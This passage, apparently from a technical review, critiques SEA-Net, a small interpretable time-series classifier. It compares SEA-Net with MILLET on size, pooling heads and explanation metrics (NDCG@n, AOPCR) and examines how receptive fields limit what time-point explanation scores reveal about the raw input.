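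MILLET is too large for such a chip. With an InceptionTime encoder and ten classes, it has 423,707 parameters, which take about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. The explanation adds almost nothing, since the gate has only 1,041 parameters and instance pooling doesn't need a gate. A smaller model therefore needs a smaller encoder.

### Splitting the convolution

In an ordinary convolution, every filter covers all the features of the previous layer. A layer with 64 input features, 64 output features and parallel filters of 5, 11 and 23 time points needs (5 + 11 + 23) × 64 × 64 = 159,744 weights. SEA-Net splits the work into two steps. A depthwise convolution filters each feature separately along time, which takes (5 + 11 + 23) × 64 = 2,496 weights. A pointwise convolution then mixes the 64 features at each time point, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Together, the two steps need about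 4% of the weights of the ordinary layer.

Most of the remaining weights are in the mixing step, so Rehman and Mondal added a bottleneck there. It reduces the 64 features to 16 and expands them back to 64, which takes 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 weights, half as many as before. However, it passes on only 16 independent combinations of features. The bottleneck cut the whole network from 57,580 to 41,324 parameters. Accuracy and NDCG@n, which measures how well an explanation finds the planted time points, changed by no more than they vary between training runs.

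The encoder has four blocks, each with two of these units and a shortcut connection around them. The main text of the paper describes six blocks, but 41,324 parameters correspond to four. The filters in later blocks skip positions, so they cover a longer stretch of the series with the same number of weights. No layer shortens the series, so each time point still gets its own embedding, with 64 numbers instead of MILLET's 128.

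### Three changes to conjunctive pooling

Rehman and Mondal criticise MILLET's conjunctive pooling, the gated average of the time-point scores, on three points and built a pooling head for each.

The first is that all classes share one gate, which in the toy series removed most of the evidence for B. The class-wise head computes a separate gate $a_{t,c}$ for each class, so that the gated score becomes

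$$e_{t,c} = a_{t,c}\left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right)$$

Using class-wise gates instead of a shared gate adds 81 parameters with ten classes, but the results show no clear benefit. Rehman and Mondal combined both heads with only one SEA-Net encoder, a wide version with 128 features. On WebTraffic, it reached an accuracy of 0.954 and an NDCG@n of 0.698 with MILLET's shared gate, compared with 0.946 and 0.686 with class-wise gates.

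The second criticism is that the gate values do not add up to a fixed total, so that class scores may depend on the length of the series. The soft-max head replaces them with weights that add up to 1:

$$S_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,c}\left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right), \qquad \alpha_{t,c} = \frac{\exp(u_{t,c}/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp(u_{l,c}/\tau)}$$

Here $u_{t,c}$ is the gate's value before the sigmoid, and the network learns the temperature τ. A high temperature gives a plain average, and a low one puts nearly all the weight on a single time point. The criticism of conjunctive pooling is weak, because conjunctive pooling already divides by the length. If the toy series ran twice in a row, its gated scores for A would be 0, 3.6, 0.5, −0.2, 0, 3.6, 0.5 and −0.2, which still average 0.975. All the series in a data set also have the same length in these experiments, so no model has to compare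 a short series with a long one.

The third criticism is the most convincing: in a long series, an average dilutes a few decisive time points. The top-k head averages only the m highest gated scores of each class:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in \mathrm{top}_m(c)} e_{t,c}, \qquad m = \lceil \kappa T \rceil$$

The fraction κ is 10% by default, so m is 101 for a WebTraffic series. If κ is 100%, the head is the same as the class-wise head.

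Suppose the head keeps only the two highest of the four time-point scores for each class in the toy series, with the same gate for both classes. The gated scores for A are 0, 3.6, 0.5 and −0.2, so its class score rises from 0.975 to (3.6 + 0.5)/2 = 2.05. For B, the two highest scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so its class score rises from 0.15 to 0.30. The probability of A rises from about 70% to 85%.

Top-k pooling also fixes the missed Peak series described earlier. In that series, a bump of 36 time points scored 5 each for Peak, but was outweighed by 972 time points that scored 0.2 each for the normal class. Averaging only the top 101 scores for each class gives Peak 36 × 5 / 101, or about 1.8, and the normal class 0.2.

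Rehman and Mondal trained 71 models on WebTraffic, including eight small encoders that they combined with each of the heads below. The table averages the results over those eight encoders. Most of the underlying figures come from one training run each. The adaptive head learns one number per class that sets where the head falls between the average and the maximum, so every time point still contributes.

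| Head | Accuracy | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | 0.917 | 0.699 |
| Soft-max | 0.910 | 0.726 |
| Adaptive class-wise | 0.911 | 0.747 |
| Top-k | 0.944 | 0.745 |

Top-k had a higher NDCG@n than the class-wise head with all eight encoders, and it was more accurate with seven and equally accurate with the eighth. Rehman and Mondal claim only the gain in NDCG@n, because the accuracy gains they compared were within the variation between runs. That is cautious, since top-k is unlikely to have been at least as accurate with all eight encoders by chance.

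More elaborate designs did not help. The worst of the seven new heads added a second stream built around the strongest time point of each class, and its accuracy ranged from 0.556 to 0.860. The head could have learned to switch this stream off, but nothing in the training loss encouraged that.

### Comparison with MILLET

To compare the models fairly, Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET the same way as SEA-Net. They trained for at most 400 epochs, held out a fifth of the training series when a dataset had at least 100, and stopped when the model no longer improved. The table also shows MILLET trained with its original 1,500-epoch procedure. MFLOPs are millions of arithmetic operations per WebTraffic series.

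| Model | Parameters | MFLOPs | WebTraffic accuracy | WebTraffic NDCG@n | UCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, bottleneck and top-k | 41,324 | 76.7 | 0.931 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| MILLET, same recipe | 423,707 | 848 | 0.888 | 0.681 | 0.827 |
| MILLET, original recipe, retrained | 423,707 | 848 | 0.918 | 0.643 | – |
| MILLET, as published | 423,707 | 848 | 0.924 | 0.674 | 0.845 |

On WebTraffic, SEA-Net beats MILLET on both measures with a tenth of the parameters. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than the averages suggest, because its three runs reached 0.888, 0.938 and 0.966, and the lowest only equalled MILLET's average. The shared recipe also seems to suit MILLET badly. With its original recipe, MILLET is only 0.013 behind, well within the standard deviation of 0.032 between SEA-Net's runs.

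SEA-Net's lead over MILLET in NDCG@n is much more reliable, because it is at least six times the standard deviation between SEA-Net's runs (0.013), whichever recipe MILLET uses. More than half of this lead remains without top-k pooling, since the same encoder with the class-wise head reached 0.733.

SEA-Net is less accurate than MILLET on the 85 UCR data sets, with better accuracy than MILLET's published results on 20, about equal accuracy on 15 and worse accuracy on 50. Rehman and Mondal attribute this to SEA-Net's small size, because the wide version, with 269,164 parameters and the class-wise head, reached an accuracy of 0.829. But its NDCG@n on WebTraffic was only 0.686, about the same as MILLET's. With MILLET's additive head, the same encoder reached an accuracy of 0.830 on the UCR archive and an NDCG@n of 0.729 on WebTraffic. That matches the retrained MILLET's UCR accuracy and improves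 on its localisation, although the WebTraffic figure comes from a single training run. Rehman and Mondal did not try the wide encoder with top-k pooling.

Wine, a UCR data set with two classes and 57 training series, accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the retrained MILLET (0.827) and the published one (0.845). The published MILLET scored 0.819 on Wine, but the retrained MILLET, two other baselines and SEA-Net all scored 0.500, the same as guessing.

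### How many time points to keep

Rehman and Mondal also trained the bottleneck model with five values of κ, using the same random seed each time.

| Fraction kept | Time points kept | Accuracy | NDCG@n | AOPCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 0.888 | 0.715 | 2.288 |
| 10% | 101 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 2.409 |
| 25% | 252 | 0.940 | 0.733 | 2.648 |
| 50% | 504 | 0.882 | 0.732 | 3.114 |
| 100% | 1,008 | 0.908 | 0.722 | 2.436 |

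The differences in the accuracy column are mostly noise. When keeping 10%, two other seeds gave 0.938 and 0.966, a larger gap than between any two values in the column. According to the paper's appendix, keeping 10% or 25% is clearly more accurate than keeping everything, but the 0.938 it cites for 10% comes from another seed. When both used the same seed, keeping 10% was less accurate than keeping everything.

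NDCG@n is best when the head keeps 10% of time points and worst when it keeps 5%. This is plausible, since WebTraffic's signatures cover 36 to 288 time points and a head that keeps only 51 ignores most of a long one. The best fraction probably depends on the length of the patterns that distinguish the classes, which users don't know if their time points are unlabelled. AOPCR, the average fall in the class score when top-ranked time points are removed, is highest at 50%.

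### One model with two AOPCR values

The two measures disagreed even more when the training changed. On WebTraffic, MILLET had an average AOPCR of 2.457 with the shared training recipe and 12.060 with its original one. This almost fivefold increase would normally suggest far better explanations, but NDCG@n fell from 0.681 to 0.643.

The reason is that class scores (logits) have no fixed scale. Suppose longer training made all the scores in the toy series five times as large. The time-point scores for A would be 0, 20, 5 and −5 instead of 0, 4, 1 and −1. The ranking of the time points and the predicted class would stay the same, but the probability of A would rise from 62% to 92%. When the deletion test removed the time points in order, the class score would fall by 5, 7.5 and 10 instead of 1, 1.5 and 2, so AOPCR would rise from 1.5 to 7.5.

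Rehman and Mondal put the difference down to the length of training, since a network that trains longer becomes more confident. Their recipe also differs in another way that probably matters as much. It uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and divides the rest among all classes. With their setting of 0.13 and ten classes, the usual formula gives targets of 88.3% for the correct class and 1.3% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class leads every other class by

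$$\ln\frac{0.883}{0.013} \approx 4.2$$

and any larger lead increases it. Early and colleagues used targets of 100%, with which the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so 1,500 epochs can make the class scores very large. Since both things changed at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

AOPCR values from differently trained models are not comparable, which affects the published values for MILLET and any study that copies another paper's results instead of retraining the models. Rehman and Mondal base their claims about explanations on NDCG@n.

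Putting the outputs on a common scale would not be enough to make the comparison fair. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that both output 1.0 when all four inputs are 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each model's weights are its correct explanation. Removing the inputs from largest weight to smallest gives an AOPC (AOPCR without the comparison with random deletion) of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

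Their solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for a given model and input, and to place the explanation between them:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

After normalisation, both linear models score 1. The normalisation would also remove the problem with MILLET, because multiplying all class scores by five would multiply every term by five and leave the result unchanged. In tests on language models, it changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations.

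The drawback is that finding the two limits takes many runs of the model. Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up a ranking step by step and keeps only the best few candidates. For a series of 1,008 time points, even keeping a single candidate would take about a million runs. Deleting the series in 20 blocks of 5% would reduce this to 420 runs, which is practical for a test.

### Scores that top-k pooling displays but does not use

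SEA-Net's top-k head computes the class score from only the highest gated scores, but the explanation includes the gated scores of all time points. For class A in the toy series, the explanation is 0, 3.6, 0.5 and −0.2, although the class score of 2.05 comes only from time points 2 and 3. If time point 4 scored −100, the explanation would show overwhelming evidence against A, but the class score would still be 2.05.

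According to an appendix table, the explanation is exactly zero wherever the head used no evidence. This contradicts the paper's formula, which copies every gated score into the explanation. The table's claim would be true if the program first set the unused scores to zero. Dividing the rest by m would then give A contributions of 0, 1.8, 0.25 and 0, which add up to its class score. The same calculation for B gives 0.05, 0, 0.25 and 0. With these values, the difference between the two rows explains exactly why A beat B, as it does with MILLET.

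This correction, however, removes most evidence against a class from the explanation, because the head doesn't use it. MILLET marked short spikes in electricity use as evidence against "washing machine". Each series in that data set has 720 time points, so SEA-Net would average the 72 highest scores for each class. As long as 72 other time points scored higher for "washing machine", the spikes could not lower its score and could only raise another appliance's. A user who sees negative values in SEA-Net's explanation would reasonably assume that they affected the class's score.

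The unused scores still show which time points would take over if the top ones were missing. If time point 2 disappeared from the toy series and the rest kept their scores, time point 1 would enter the average. This replacement makes deletion tests harder to interpret. Removing the top 101 time points from a window of 288 leaves 187 that may still support the class, so the class score could stay high even if the explanation were correct.

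SEA-Net's high NDCG@n also depends partly on scores that the head does not use. About three quarters of the possible window lengths in WebTraffic are above 101 time points. For the longest window, an explanation that marked only 101 time points, all of them correct, would score about 0.46. The displayed explanation can score higher because it also ranks time points below the cut-off. NDCG@n therefore shows that the encoder detects the signature along much of its length, which helps locate it, but not that all those time points contributed to the answer.

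The only direct comparison of deletion curves on a common scale favours MILLET over SEA-Net. Rehman and Mondal took one series from each of four WebTraffic classes and plotted the fall in the class score as a fraction of its original value. In three of the four, MILLET, trained with its original recipe, had the larger area between the curve for its own deletion order and the curve for a random order. Four series is a very small sample, and the substitution of time points puts top-k at a disadvantage. Still, SEA-Net's better localisation is not evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

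### Memory, speed and evidence

SEA-Net's weights take up about 160 kilobytes, well below the one-megabyte limit. Storing them as 8-bit integers would reduce their size to about 40 kilobytes, but Rehman and Mondal did not try this or run the model on a microcontroller.

Such a chip also has limited working memory, which the network needs for the outputs of its layers. On a graphics processor, SEA-Net's peak memory was higher than MILLET's (179.0 against 112.3 megabytes). The bottleneck reduces the number of weights but not the size of a layer's output. For one WebTraffic series, a layer produces 64 × 1,008 numbers, or about 258 kilobytes at four bytes each, which is more than all the weights together. Shortening the series inside the network would save memory but make the explanation coarser. Rehman and Mondal also suggest processing the series as a stream.

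SEA-Net needs one-eleventh as many operations as MILLET but was only 1.6 times as fast, because memory access limits the speed of depthwise convolutions. A plain fully convolutional network with a conjunctive head was about twice as fast as SEA-Net, although it needs seven times as many operations. Training SEA-Net also takes longer. The models may rank differently on a microcontroller, so these timings don't show whether SEA-Net is the best choice for one.

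Rehman and Mondal argue that earlier networks for small devices give only a label. But any of those networks that ends in GAP and a linear layer could also give signed time-point scores through class activation maps. Rehman and Mondal did not test their encoder with this simplest option, so we don't know how much SEA-Net's heads improve on it.

All the evidence on localisation comes from WebTraffic, where Rehman and Mondal also compared their 71 designs. They chose the bottleneck model with top-k pooling, which ranks only 22nd by accuracy, but it may still suit WebTraffic's smooth daily waves and single windows better than it suits other data. They trained only a few of the 71 models more than once. On the UCR archive, which includes the heartbeat recordings, they could measure only AOPCR.

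## Which part of the input a time-point score depends on

In a network with global average pooling (GAP) or conjunctive pooling, the time-point scores account exactly for the class score (apart from the bias, if a map leaves it out). This holds only for the last layer, because the network computes each score from an embedding that the encoder computed from many raw measurements. In WebTraffic, which has one value every ten minutes, a high score at 10:00 may therefore reflect an event at 09:30, three time points earlier.

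In the toy series, the highest score for "abnormal" fell on time point 2, where a loose electrode had caused noise, while the sign of a heart attack was at time point 3. If the encoder has a filter that covers three positions, the embedding of time point 2 depends on time points 1, 2 and 3. The high score may then come from the sign of the heart attack, in which case a doctor who dismissed the diagnosis because of the noise would be wrong.

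### How many measurements one score can reach

The stretch of raw input that can influence one embedding is its receptive field. Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, give its length for filters that move one position at a time. Dilation, which spaces a filter's values $\delta$ positions apart, adds one factor. For filters of length $k_l$ in layer l, the length is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\,\delta_l$$

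The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three layers with filters of 8, 5 and 3 positions, so its receptive field is r = 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14. ResNet repeats these three layers three times, so r = 1 + 3 × 13 = 40. InceptionTime has six modules with parallel filters of 10, 20 and 40 positions. Only the longest filter in each module determines r, which is 1 + 6 × 39 = 235.

SEA-Net's main model starts with a filter of 7 positions. It then has four blocks of two layers each, with a longest filter of 23 positions and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so r = 1 + 6 + 2 × 22 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 667. The wide version has six blocks, with dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 16.

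| Encoder | Receptive field (time points) | Duration in WebTraffic | Share of a WebTraffic series |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 1% |
| ResNet | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4% |
| InceptionTime | 235 | 39 hours | 23% |
| SEA-Net, four blocks | 667 | 4.6 days | 66% |
| SEA-Net, wide | 2,075 | 14 days | 100% |

Wang and colleagues wrote that class activation maps find the contributing region "in the raw data". This is nearly right for their FCN, where each score depends only on input within about seven time points of it. In InceptionTime, a score can depend on input about 120 time points away. Heartbeats in ECG200 are only 96 time points long, so every InceptionTime score there may depend on the whole heartbeat.

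Rehman and Mondal describe each SEA-Net embedding as a summary of "a local, finite region". Their example is a filter of 5 positions, which spans 65 time points at a dilation of 16. But the region is hardly local for the filter of 23 positions, which spans 353 time points at the same dilation, about two thirds of a series. Stacking layers widens the region further.

The same arithmetic weakens their claim that top-k pooling bases the prediction on an explicit subset of time points. The head averages only 101 scores per class, but if these are adjacent, the embeddings behind them can depend on 101 + 666 = 767 of the 1,008 measurements.

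Filters that skip positions widen the receptive field further, because each skip multiplies the reach of all later layers. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) gives formulas for the first and last measurements that an embedding depends on in such networks.

### Influence near the centre

The receptive field limits which measurements can affect a time point's score, and most of the influence usually comes from its middle. Two layers with filters of three positions have a receptive field of five measurements. These have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the embedding, so with equal filter weights the middle measurement has three times the influence of either end. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve as networks get deeper and covers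 only a fraction of the receptive field.

A rough estimate for SEA-Net assumes equal weights within each filter and ignores the shortcut connections. The input's influence on a time-point score then spreads around that point with a standard deviation of about 70 time points, so about 95% of it comes from within 140 time points on either side. In WebTraffic, this window covers almost two days, while the shortest signatures last six hours. The shortcuts should narrow the window, and training can narrow or widen it.

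*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) measures the effective receptive field of a trained network by computing the gradient of one feature with respect to every pixel, setting negative values to zero and adding up the results over many images. The same calculation would work for a time-point score, with one backward pass per series.

On WebTraffic, NDCG@n rose with the receptive field, from the FCN through ResNet and InceptionTime (all with class activation maps) to SEA-Net's main model with its own scores. This is indirect evidence that the scores stay close to their causes, because if wide fields moved scores far from the signatures, the networks with the widest fields would be expected to locate them worst. The narrow networks were also less accurate, probably because a field of 14 time points is too short to recognise a signature of 36 to 288. A wide field can therefore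 improve localisation, at least when the patterns are long.

### Other routes for distant information

Near the ends of a series, the filters also cover padding, which is made up of invented values beyond the series. If the series is long enough, this affects r − 1 embeddings, which in WebTraffic means 13 for the FCN, 234 for InceptionTime and 666 for SEA-Net. Early and colleagues use replicate padding, which removes the false signal that zeros create at the ends, but the encoder still processes values that nobody measured.

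An experiment in *InceptionTime* shows how much a network can learn from the ends of a series. The series consisted of weak noise with one raised stretch, a tenth of the series long, and the class depended only on the position of this stretch. A convolution treats all positions alike and GAP discards the order, so the network can tell the classes apart only if some embeddings have both the raised stretch and an end of the series in their receptive field. Accuracy rose with the size of the receptive field, and longer series needed a larger one. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this need to the longer patterns in longer series, but the distance to the ends also grows. In such a network, the decisive scores may lie between the pattern and the end, where the raw series contains only noise.

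MILLET's positional encoding makes part of every score depend on the time point's position and not on any measurement. Adding the encoding lowered AOPCR on all three data sets in the test of MILLET's components, by 1.241 on BeetleFly, 0.225 on FaceAll and 0.121 on Lightning7. AOPCR is a noisy measure, but the drops are consistent with this effect. A user could see this part by running the model on a flat series and plotting the scores.

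Rehman and Mondal normalise each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the encoder processes it. If noise adds a single spike of 30 to a normalised series of 1,008 values, normalising the series again shrinks all the other values by about 27%, so the spike can change scores several days away.

One SEA-Net variant uses channel gates, which multiply each feature of every embedding by a factor between 1 and 2. It computes these factors from the average of the embeddings over the whole series, so each time point's score depends on the rest of the series. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a time point's score and another contributes −2, giving a score of 1. If the rest of the series pushes the first factor close to 1 and the second close to 2, the score becomes about 3 − 4 = −1. An event on Monday can therefore turn Friday's evidence for a class into evidence against it.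 The variant still located the signatures almost as well as the main model (0.750 against 0.765) and was more accurate, so these sign changes may matter little in practice.

Self-attention lets any position in a transformer use information from any other. Rehman and Mondal rejected a transformer encoder partly because it "removes the bounded receptive field that the interpretation relies on". On WebTraffic, each position in their own wide encoder can also depend on the whole series, because the encoder's receptive field is twice as long as the series.

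### Testing last-layer maps against the raw input

In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on time series. They trained two convolutional networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second ECGs with 5,000 time points. One network had a receptive field of 300 time points (0.6 seconds) and the other 5,000 (10 seconds). They then overwrote the measurements in the order given by each of 13 explanation methods and recorded how quickly the model's loss rose.

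The table compares a last-layer map from a variant of Grad-CAM with two methods that score the measurements themselves. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output back through the layers to the input by fixed rules. Input times gradient multiplies each measurement by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Removed points were replaced with either zeros or a straight line between the remaining points. Higher values are better.

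| Ranking | Short field, line | Long field, line | Short field, zeros | Long field, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| Input times gradient | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

In each column, one of the two input-level methods clearly beat the last-layer map, but which one depended entirely on the replacement, so the test doesn't show which method to trust. The second column is the most informative about mixing. Every embedding in that network can depend on about half of the recording or more, yet the last-layer map did far better than a random order. This suggests that positions in the map kept some of their meaning, although the same map did no better than chance when the replacement was zeros.

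In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image network whose final layers ignored the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature map. This blocked 64% of the map but hid only the bottom 24% of the photograph, because the receptive fields of the remaining five rows reached far down the image. Similarly, when SEA-Net's top-k head discards last-layer positions, much of the raw input can still affect the prediction.

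Most Grad-CAM-type methods highlighted parts of the hidden strip, although the network could not use it. They give each feature one weight for the whole map, even where the later layers ignore that feature. HiResCAM, which weights every position separately, is the exception. This failure does not affect networks with GAP and a linear last layer, because they apply the same weights at every position.

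### Narrow receptive fields and their cost

If the receptive field is short, a time-point score can depend only on input near that time point. Brendel and Bethge (2019) applied this idea to photographs in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet with 1 × 1 filters, so that each embedding depended on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scored every patch, and the average of the patch scores gave the class scores. They noted that it is unclear how ordinary class activation maps relate to the pixels.

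BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with patches of 17 pixels and 87.6% with patches of 33 pixels. VGG-16, a standard network that isn't limited to small patches, reached 90.1%. BagNet was also slower, processing 155 images per second compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50, because it shrinks the image less between layers.

A BagNet's explanation holds for the raw input. If several parts of a photograph are changed and they are far enough apart, the total change in a class score is exactly the sum of the changes each part causes alone. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely other networks follow this rule by masking patches one at a time and then all together. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. This test needs only a model's outputs, so it would also work on time series.

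*Video BagNet* (2023) applies the same restriction to the time axis of videos. For ECGs, *Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification* (2023) argues that a small receptive field already contains enough information. With a large receptive field, the embeddings that GAP averages all describe the same region, so averaging them adds little.

Goettling and colleagues' results support this for atrial fibrillation. They chose a short field of 0.6 seconds so that each embedding would cover at most one heartbeat at 100 beats per minute. On 986 unseen recordings, accuracy was 94.01% with the short field and 95.00% with the long one, a difference of about ten recordings. A weighted combination of both networks reached 95.33%. The short-field network relied mainly on the small waves between the main spikes of the heartbeats, and the long-field network on the spikes themselves.

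A narrow receptive field limits how far away the input affecting a score can be, but it doesn't determine what the network learns from that input. Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* that the length of a single heartbeat's waves also carries information about rhythm. They therefore first trained the long-field network to predict how much the spacing between beats varies, then trained it to detect atrial fibrillation with some layers fixed. With eight fixed layers, the relevance of the main spikes was 145% higher than in the original network, but accuracy fell to 87.02%, compared with 95.23% with three fixed layers.

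A narrow receptive field reduces accuracy more when the patterns are long. The FCN in effect has a narrow field, and with GAP its accuracy was 0.178 below InceptionTime's on WebTraffic but only 0.025 below on the UCR archive. The two networks also differ in size and depth, so the receptive field may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested different versions of InceptionTime. On the UCR archive, versions with three modules and one module, whose receptive fields cover 118 and 40 time points, were significantly less accurate than the standard version with six. Doubling the number of modules did not help. Shortening the filters was less harmful. On series of 701 to 1,000 time points, the version labelled 8 had a better average rank than the standard one (1.50 against 1.80), but on series of 81 to 250 time points the standard version ranked better (1.42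 against 1.89). If 8 is the length of the longest filter, that version's receptive field is only 43 time points. Each group contained only about 15 data sets, so the effect of a narrow field on accuracy is hard to predict without training both versions.

TimeSliver is also a narrow-field classifier, since its segments cover at most ten time points in most of its tests. The classifier in *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (2023) is another. It uses no neural network and describes a series by the short patterns that occur in it.

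### Checking scores on the raw input

For a network with a wide receptive field, the simplest correction is to display a stretch of the input instead of a point. *Interpretation of Deep Temporal Representations by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (2020) traces strongly activated positions back to the input through their receptive fields. With the FCN, this turns each high score into a stretch of 14 time points, which a doctor can easily inspect, but with SEA-Net it would mark most of the series. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (2025) clusters the features of a convolutional ECG network over time and shows how uncertain each assignment is, but the clusters still contain information from the surrounding signal.

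Input-level methods such as SHAP assign scores directly to the measurements, so they can show which ones inside the receptive field matter. Explaining a whole class score this way requires choosing replacement values and running the model many times, since the 500 runs in the MILLET comparison were far too few.

SHAP needs much less computation to explain one suspicious time-point score than to explain the class score with all 1,008 measurements. Without padding and whole-series normalisation, only the measurements in its receptive field can affect a time-point score. The FCN's receptive field has 14 measurements, so an exact calculation takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs on a very short input, roughly the computation of 230 runs on a full WebTraffic series. InceptionTime's has 235, which is too many for an exact calculation, but if they are grouped into 24 blocks of up to ten, Shapley value sampling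 needs 25 runs per random order.

For SEA-Net, a user could overwrite two hours of the series at a time and record how the score at 10:00 changes. Covering the network's receptive field would take 56 runs. If the score drops sharply only when the values around 09:30 are overwritten, the user has found the event, provided the replacement values don't affect the score themselves.
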